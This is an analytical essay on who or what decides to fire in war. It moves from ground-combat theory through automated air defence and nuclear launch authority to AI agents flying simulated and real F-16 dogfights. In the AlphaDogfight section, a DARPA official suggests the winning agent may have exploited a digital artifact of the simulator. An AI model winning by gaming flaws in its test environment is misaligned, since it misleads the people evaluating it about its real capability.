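The political scientist Stephen Biddle offers a rival explanation of such results in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that modern weapons can destroy almost anything their users can see, so armies survive by making themselves hard to see and hit. Soldiers use cover and spread out. Small units move independently while others suppress the enemy with fire, and infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. Commanders defend in depth and hold back reserves. Biddle calls these methods the modern system and argues that how well an army uses them explains more about who wins than its numbers or equipment do.

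One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood, in July 1944. After a huge bombardment, three British armoured divisions attacked on a narrow front near Caen. They advanced quickly, then ran into German guns and reserves placed several miles deep, and lost several hundred tanks. The theory of tempo holds that an attack that moves fast enough should unbalance the defender. According to Biddle's theory, depth gives a defender time to recover, so the same attack would break through a thin front like the one at Sedan but stall at Caen. Both theories can be partly right, because reserves help only if somebody sends them in time.

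The 1991 ground war against Iraq is weaker evidence for the value of speed than it first appears. It lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost fewer than one soldier killed for every 3,000 it deployed. Biddle's 1996 article "Victory Misunderstood" examines a fight on 26 February at a map line called 73 Easting, where American cavalry met part of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. One American troop of about 140 soldiers destroyed dozens of armoured vehicles in less than half an hour without losing any of its own. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through the blowing sand. The Iraqis had posted too few lookouts to give warning, and had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles marked the tanks' positions and did not stop American shells.

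Biddle then varied one condition at a time in a computer simulation of the battle. Simulated American losses rose steeply if the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly, and also if the Americans had lacked their technical advantages. He concluded that good technology is most deadly against an enemy who makes mistakes. This fits the experience of US Marines, who attacked elsewhere with older tanks and also lost very few people. The results depend on how well the simulation represents the battle, but the study is one of the few attempts to separate causes that occurred together.

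Speed at higher levels had a different effect. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, complained that his main armoured corps had moved too slowly to trap the Republican Guard, a substantial part of which escaped. The corps won its battles by a wide margin at the pace it chose. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996), an early version of part of Watts's book, likewise argues that friction, the accumulation of errors and accidents, kept the coalition from important goals despite the lopsided result. A faster corps might have left less of the Iraqi army intact, though its own casualties could hardly have been lower.

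### Why speed and training are hard to separate

A well-trained crew sees the enemy sooner, decides sooner and shoots more accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained tank crews take four seconds to fire and hit 60 percent of the time, while untrained crews take eight seconds and hit 30 percent. The trained crews will win most duels, but their record of wins cannot show how much firing four seconds sooner contributed, because every fast crew was also more accurate. To find out, an army would have to slow down some trained crews or speed up some untrained ones, which armies don't do in a war.

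Software that halves an untrained crew's decision time makes the crew faster but not more skilled. The Korean ratio, the fall of France and the 1991 casualty figures all involved forces that had both speed and skill, so they cannot predict what faster software would achieve for a force without that skill.

The same overlap affects the dispute between Biddle and Boyd. Small units can move independently only if their leaders may act without waiting for orders, so Biddle's modern system includes some of the delegation that Boyd recommended. A German success could therefore support either Boyd's case for tempo or Biddle's case for good tactics.

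The historical record contains even less evidence about who should decide, because the people in contact made most of these choices and there is little to compare them with. The best-known cases involve officers who exceeded their orders. After General Heinz Guderian crossed the Meuse, his superiors twice told him to halt, and he persuaded them to let him continue. Captain H. R. McMaster, who led the troop at 73 Easting, drove past the line where he was supposed to halt, because stopping would have let the Iraqis recover. People still tell these stories partly because both officers succeeded, and officers who pushed on and lost their units rarely become examples.

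In Korea, one local decision went badly. On 8 October 1950, two American pilots sent to attack a North Korean airfield mistakenly strafed one near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Union. Washington apologised, and the Air Force removed the pilots' group commander. According to the Air Force History and Museums Program's *Mig Alley* (2000), some people later believed the attack helped keep the Soviets out of the war by showing American resolve, but it also provoked them into sending more aircraft to the region.

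## Authority granted in advance: automated air defence and nuclear launch

Air defence and nuclear forces offer better evidence than the combat record about who should decide. In both, a weapon may arrive before a commander can receive a report and respond, so since the 1950s governments have had to decide in advance who or what may fire, and under what conditions. When air defences killed the wrong people, official inquiries reconstructed several of the decisions, one almost second by second.

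### How crews divide the work with machines

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, leaves people the least to do. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and has a range of only about a mile, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five or six seconds. The gun finds and tracks targets with its own radars, and in automatic mode it fires at any object whose speed and course fall within preset limits. The crew chooses the mode and can stop the gun from firing.

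Aegis, the system that links a cruiser's or destroyer's main radar to its missiles, gives officers more choices. They can approve each shot or select a mode called Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at qualifying targets unless somebody stops it. Officers write the qualifying rules, known as doctrine statements, before the fight. A rule might cover any object within 20 miles that is flying below 1,000 feet and closing on the ship at more than 600 knots. A captain might switch that rule on in a war against a navy with sea-skimming missiles and leave it off near a busy airport.

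Israel's Iron Dome has defended against short-range rockets since 2011. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and crews normally fire only at those heading for towns or other protected places. People therefore make one of the most important choices, which places to protect, before any rocket takes off.

The US Army's Patriot must handle a wider range of targets. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The computers classify each object and, as MIT Technology Review explains, display the results to operators as icons on a screen. The battery also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF).

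Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot and other Army air defences for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* explains that Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while its automatic mode leaves one only on the loop, able to halt a shot. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a wrong shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly. Hawley mainly objects that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

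A weapon's mode is only one of several things that determine whether it fires. A Patriot launcher can be on standby or ready, and rules of engagement can forbid a shot that the equipment would allow. A Phalanx gun can be in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, as one was aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes on the day the ship shot down an airliner.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis ship Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's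 testimony with the ship's data tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance, nautical miles | Height on the tapes | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just airborne | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator sees a military IFF code and reports a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
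| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The aircraft crosses the 20-mile line, and the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 feet | Soon after this point, a sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The tapes show that the aircraft climbed throughout and sent only a civilian code. The operator who saw the military code had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions let signals travel unusually far that morning, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground.

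The error about height is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude. The sailor who reported a descent had a console that would have shown a climb, and by the end he was yelling. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they already believe.

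Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four minutes, most of which he spent on the gunboats. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. But reading a number off a console takes a second or two, so the shortage of time only partly explains the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending. The reviewing officers disagreed about how much that report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

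Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers, but that does not mean the computers should have had the authority to fire. Rogers had announced that he would shoot at 20 miles, and then waited. An automatic rule with the same condition would have launched about a minute and a half earlier.

The inquiry also allows a rare comparison between two captains who assessed the same track. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, and her captain judged the aircraft no threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember this. The Sides captain was right, but he was under less pressure, because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and Sides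 was not fighting gunboats.

Fogarty recommended an altitude display on the large screens, IFF equipment whose listening area follows the selected aircraft, and training in picking out airliners in a war zone. He proposed no punishments and no change to the rules of engagement, which the Navy had relaxed after the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode. Afterwards commanders told captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire.

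A person with a few seconds and no outside help can make the same error with less automation. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines Flight 655 alongside Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian missile crew shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said that the crew had failed to realign their radar after moving it, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired anyway. Air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was, so a working link to a higher headquarters might have saved it.

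### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed that eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, cites US Central Command as saying that crews did not engage six other missiles because of where they would land. Patriots also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

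The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* attributes the shootdown to a misidentification, in which the battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. British investigators thought that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that it would probably have stopped classifying the jet as a missile if the crew had waited.

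Other safeguards had already failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had not worked. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating on its own because of a gap in its communications equipment. US investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This arrangement failed on 2 April.

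1. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.
2. The officer in charge there ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley says that he meant only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

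Accounts differ on what happened first. Hawley says that interference between radars created a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for that missile. The official summary, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that a battery mistook the jet for a missile. On either account, a person had to give an order before the weapon could fire, but he did not realise that the order would launch it.

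Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots wrongly engaged only about one flight in 20,000. There were some 4,500 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile engaged, so even a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong shots. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have accounted for about 0.2 percent of engagements. A setting that suits a massive missile attack can therefore be reckless when enemy missiles are rare.

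After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and repairs to the IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it was changing hardware, software and procedures. The Army had also admitted, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

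Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He credits the Army with teaching crews to question the computer, but says that training remained too short and that crews in tests still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode is called. Psychologists have since studied automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, in laboratories.

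### What the successful interceptions show

Automatic and near-automatic defences have also saved ships and cities. On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Israel's armed forces claim that Iron Dome stops around 90 percent of the rockets it engages, though some outside analysts dispute such figures. Hawley accepts that the calculations for defending against ballistic missiles are too complex and hurried for a person to approve each step.

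Phalanx identifies targets by how they move, so it can fire at things that are not missiles. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy strips released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though the crew ejected safely. In both cases, the damage was limited because the gun has a range of a mile and fired for only a few seconds.

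Software can also fail by not firing. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. Its radar therefore looked for the Scud in the wrong place and showed the operators nothing to engage. A supervisor on the loop can veto a bad shot but cannot easily notice when the system fails to engage a real threat.

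A large enough attack can overwhelm even a fast automatic defence. The Conway Daily Sun published an expert's account of how Hamas did this to Iron Dome in October 2023 with many thousands of cheap rockets and missiles.

### Eisenhower's advance authorizations

In the 1950s the United States planned to stop Soviet bombers with nuclear-armed missiles and rockets, and the defenders might not have had time to ask the White House for permission. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower gave advance approval for using nuclear weapons in air defence. He widened the authority in 1957, and by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had written instructions. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published declassified documents on the policy in 1998 and 2001.

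A commander could use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or its major forces abroad if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. For a nuclear attack on the country itself, the authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president. The instructions also warned against acting on an accident or false information.

The obvious weakness was the condition about communications, because a headquarters in the Pacific might not be able to tell a broken cable from a destroyed capital. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the arrangement in place but ordered that nuclear weapons in Europe be fitted with electronic locks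 that troops could open only with a code. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968. A conventional attack no longer called for a nuclear reply, and a reply to a nuclear attack could be limited to either the Soviet Union or China.

No commander ever used this authority. That is some evidence of restraint, but it does not show how well commanders would have judged a real emergency, since none lost contact with Washington during an attack.

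### Launch on warning and the president's sole authority

Long-range missiles further shortened the time available to decide. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take ten to fifteen. Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. If detecting and assessing a land-based attack takes five minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes another five, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes ten, the president has about ten minutes to decide.

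Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. Advisers may be on the call, and officers use codes to confirm who is speaking, but no one else has to agree. This process is highly centralized but still fast, because the president chooses from a short list of options that staff prepared long before. Crews of land-based missiles can launch within minutes, and no one can recall a missile after launch.

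The deadline is partly a choice, because submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. A president who waited would lose many land-based missiles but could still retaliate. American policy has been to keep the ability to launch on warning without depending on it.

### Three false alarms

Three well-documented false alarms show how people handled such a deadline.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | How people recognised it as false |
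|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, for about six minutes | A large Soviet attack on the United States | A training scenario had got into the live warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, and these showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980, from about 2:26 a.m. in Washington | Two submarine-launched missiles, then many more, then none, then land-based missiles | A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar | The numbers made no sense, command centres saw different things, and the sensors showed nothing |
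| 26 September 1983, just after midnight in Moscow | One American missile, then four more | Sunlight reflected from clouds into a satellite's sensors | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning, and ground radars later saw no missiles |

In the American cases, officers could check the alarm against the sensors that should have produced it, and they could take steps short of a nuclear launch. In 1979, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines, which they could shut down again.

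Petrov had less evidence to work with. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that Moscow feared retaliation. Petrov reported a false alarm before the radars could show whether missiles were coming. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. His first reason relied on an understanding of the enemy's strategy that the satellite could not supply, and he later admitted it was partly a guess. If the attack had been real, his superiors would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond.

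Three correct judgements out of three do not show how reliably people judge such alarms, because a bad enough mistake might have left nobody alive to record it. After the American alarms, engineers moved software testing away from the live system and added checks for corrupted messages, which made false warnings less likely to reach a decision-maker.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, as another way to reduce the pressure on the launch decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, later described roughly how it operated.

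1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shock and radiation.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether communications with the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. These officers could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

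According to Yarynich, planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Western writers often call the system the "Dead Hand", which suggests that it would launch by itself. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't check how much control people have over today's version.

Perimeter was meant to let leaders decide more slowly. A leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Advance authority usually speeds up the first shot, but Perimeter removed a reason to hurry. However, a small group of officers might have to decide on nuclear war with almost no information beyond the sensors' report and the loss of contact with Moscow. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter anyone who did not know about it.

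### The 2024 statement on nuclear control

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

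The Lima statement is short and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but all three false alarms began earlier, in the systems that detect and report an attack. If software merged the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment, a president could keep the final decision but lose the independent checks that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. A pledge to keep at least two separate sources of warning, and to let officers see each of them, would address that danger more directly.

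### Why attacking is different

Delegation worked best in air defence when the task was narrow, the threat was easy to recognise and somebody could stop the weapon. Patriot could engage ballistic missiles automatically largely because no aircraft flies the paths they do. The category in which it placed the Tornado was much more loosely defined. Operators' ability to stop the weapon was of little use in 2003, because the Army had trained them to trust the computer and one of them did not know what his order would do.

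Weapons that search for targets usually lack the first two advantages. An incoming missile's approach helps identify it, but a truck carrying a launcher may look like any other truck, and civilian trucks will outnumber launchers much as friendly flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The enemy can also park the launcher next to a school or build a decoy, whereas a missile has to fly towards its target to hit it.

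Waiting also has different consequences. The crew of the Stark hesitated, and 37 of them died within moments. When a drone lets a suspicious truck go, the attacker usually loses only a chance to strike, which may come again. Under the rule that weighs a wrong shot against a missed threat, the attacker should therefore demand more certainty before firing, unless the truck is about to launch something.

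An attack by a drone behind enemy lines can also be harder to stop. A Phalanx is bolted to the ship whose crew supervises it, but a drone may lose its link just when its operator sees the mistake. An error on foreign territory may provoke a response before anyone can explain it. A timer and a boundary would limit the damage without requiring a link, as short range does for a Phalanx.

Some attacks are closer to the defensive case. If merchant ships have left a stretch of ocean, a missile sent to find a warship there has a narrow task and a fairly recognisable target. In the Strait of Hormuz, the same missile would have to distinguish the warship from the tankers around it.

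## Simulated dogfights and games between humans and machines

Phalanx and Patriot fire according to rules that people wrote. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained software that learns its own tactics and tested it against skilled people in simulated dogfights and video games. Organisers can repeat these contests under identical conditions and slow the machine down to see how much its speed matters.

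### Five fights in August 2020

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the AlphaDogfight Trials in September 2019. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, had less than a year to build a program that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator, describe the contest in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022).

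A small company, Heron Systems, won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials with Falco, an agent (a program that chooses its own actions). On 20 August 2020 Falco fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, whom the organisers identified only by his call sign, Banger. Falco won all five fights, and according to the Center for Public Integrity Banger never fired a shot. He was not unusually weak, since *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of that course 5 to 0.

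Both companies used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

1. The agent reads the state of the fight and sets the throttle and the control surfaces.
2. The simulator works out what happens and returns a reward, for example for damaging the opponent.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.
4. The agent repeats this against many opponents, which may include earlier copies of itself.

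An untrained agent almost never hits anything, so rewarding it only for damage teaches it very little. Lockheed Martin's engineers added rewards for pointing the nose at the opponent and getting behind its tail, partly on the advice of fighter pilots. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks, in billions of dogfights against 102 other agents with different styles, according to Aviation Week's report on the match, *DARPA*. Unlike Banger, Falco could not learn during the match.

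The simulator's rules were simple:

- Both sides flew the same model of F-16, and against Banger neither started with an advantage.
- The agent received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and the damage each had taken, with no sensor error.
- There were no missiles and no real gun. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose.
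- An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

With the distance d in feet, the damage was

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

so an aircraft did twice as much damage from 1,000 feet (0.8) as from 2,000 feet (0.4).

Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed him roughly the same information. He sat in a chair, so he felt none of the g-forces of a hard turn.

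Falco usually attacked head-on as the two aircraft first met. If each flies at 250 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 in about 1.5 seconds. A pilot who needs a quarter of a second to notice and correct an aiming error can make six corrections in that time. Falco, which adjusted its controls about ten times a second, could make fifteen.

Falco also benefited because the simulator did not enforce training safety rules, which bar American pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or firing from nearly head-on. Banger said his habits made him reluctant to fly so close, and that Falco exploited this. In the fifth fight he dived towards the 1,000-foot floor, where earlier versions of Heron's agent had often crashed. He survived longer but still lost, because Heron had corrected the fault.

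Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told The Next Web (2020) that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

### Speed or better choices

Falco won the contest even though many of its rivals seemed to adjust their controls about fifty times a second, five times as often as it did, according to its lead developer, Ben Bell. He thought it won because it flew smoothly. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent attacked each other nose to nose, Lockheed Martin's kept drifting off target for fractions of a second.

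Lockheed Martin's own tests suggest the same. Its agent consisted of several policies, each trained for one style of fighting, and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. The engineers tested each version in 300 fights against three of their other agents. One policy, which manoeuvred into position behind the opponent, had a slow form and a fast one.

| Version | What the engineers changed | Wins minus losses in 300 fights |
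|---|---|---|
| First | Positioning policy acts 10 times a second | 52 |
| Second | Positioning policy acts 50 times a second, after one week of training | 56 |
| Fifth | Same policy, after two weeks of training | 77 |
| Contest entry | Same policy after three weeks, plus a third policy and different rewards | 134 |

The fast policy also had a new penalty for flying too close, so the first two rows differ in more than speed. Chance alone could produce a gap of 20 between two versions. The contest entry's lead is too large for chance to explain, and it acted no more often than the second version.

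Ten actions a second is still faster than a person, so these results do not show how the agent would perform with human reaction times. Designers of game-playing programs have tested that more directly.

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In matches published in January 2019, it beat two professionals 5 to 0 each. It averaged fewer actions per minute than they did but could make many precise ones within a few seconds of battle. It also saw every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see them all. A version that had to use the camera lost its only live game to one of the two professionals, though it had trained for only a week.

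DeepMind then tightened the limits. The next version used the camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It took about a tenth of a second to act on what it saw, and looked at the game about every 0.37 seconds on average. It still ranked above 99.8 percent of the game's ranked human players. An earlier stage of the same program, which had only learned to imitate recorded human games, ranked above 84 percent under the same limits. The improvement therefore came from using its actions better, which includes precision as well as strategy, since a program's clicks land exactly where it aims them.

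OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2 to 0 in April 2019. The year before, OpenAI had lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is close to a person's. The developers' impression was that its play did not visibly change and that its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. However, the program still received the game's data directly instead of looking at a screen.

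Two other experiments gave agents a human-like reaction delay. DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III with a delay of about a quarter of a second, and strong human players won only 21 percent of games against them. In 2018, Vlad Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with a delay to play the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Standard training methods produced much worse players once the delay reached human length. Adding a network that predicted the state of the game when the delayed action took effect restored much of the lost skill, and the resulting agent did well against professionals.

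Reflexes matter more in some games than in others, and good prediction can partly replace them. A head-on gun attack is probably closer to the fighting game than to StarCraft. DeMay and colleagues describe no match in which Falco was slowed to human reaction times, so nobody knows how many of the five fights it would have won that way.

### The X-62A

The trials prepared the way for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which put such agents into a real jet. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it while pilots on board stand ready to take over. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reported 12 flights by AI agents in December 2022, all against simulated opponents.

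At Edwards Air Force Base in September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The base says the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, they updated the agent overnight and flew it again the next morning.

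DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the fights without saying who had won. Officials told Breaking Defense that they were withholding the results for national security reasons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the programme's manager, told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. That is a sensible aim for a first test, but without the results outsiders can't judge how well the agent fought.

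The best public clue to how the AI performs against pilots in real aircraft came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024. He told a conference that three versions of the AI had flown about a dozen situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying, "It was roughly an even fight." He thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot. This is one passenger's impression, and Kendall strongly supported the technology, but the result he described was much closer than the AI's 5 to 0 win in 2020. The agents and the pilot were different from those of 2020, and the aircraft could simulate missiles as well as guns. Real air and safety distances may also have reduced the AI's advantage. Nobody has published enough to separate these causes.

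Researchers have published more about safety. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 tests of software that keeps the X-62A within set limits. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break those limits, and the software passed all 14 tests.

In 2025 the X-62A still lacked real sensors, jamming and uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot. In tests in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A into position against a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers usually simulate such data because real readings are noisy and incomplete.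 Lockheed Martin did not say how many attempts had failed or whether the T-38 had tried to escape. The tests also covered only the intercept, which comes before a dogfight.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a more ordinary F-16. Engineers had added a kit to the jet without changing its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The announcement included no combat results, and the programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about whether combat AI would perform reliably in war.

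### Centaur and long-range fighting

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that the important choices in fights beyond visual range are when to use radar and when to fire. The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Centaur, an agent for such fights, in a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025.

Only the third flight pitted Centaur against a real aircraft, a Gripen D with a human crew. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E found its target with its own sensors and that both fighters also received data from an airborne radar aircraft. In some runs the testers cut off the command data to see whether Centaur could manage without it. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when the pilot should fire a simulated missile, so the decision to shoot stayed with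 the pilot.

Saab published no score. Marcus Wandt, its chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win such a fight, and he expected pilots' remaining chances to shrink fast.

In November 2026 Saab announced that its own AI agents had flown the Gripen E in long-range scenarios. The agents had trained in simulation first, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Again, no result against a human pilot appeared. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reported that Saab expects operational testing or use within months. Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, was more cautious, saying that the harder problem was turning successful flights into a dependable capability, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar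 Saab på AI i Gripen*.

### From contests to combat

Falco started each fight with a perfect view of its enemy. Most airmen shot down over Southeast Asia did not notice the attack in time, so contests like Falco's skip detection, the stage that decided most of those fights. The Gripen and X-62A flights narrow this gap, because an agent that flies using its own sensors has to cope with missing and noisy data.

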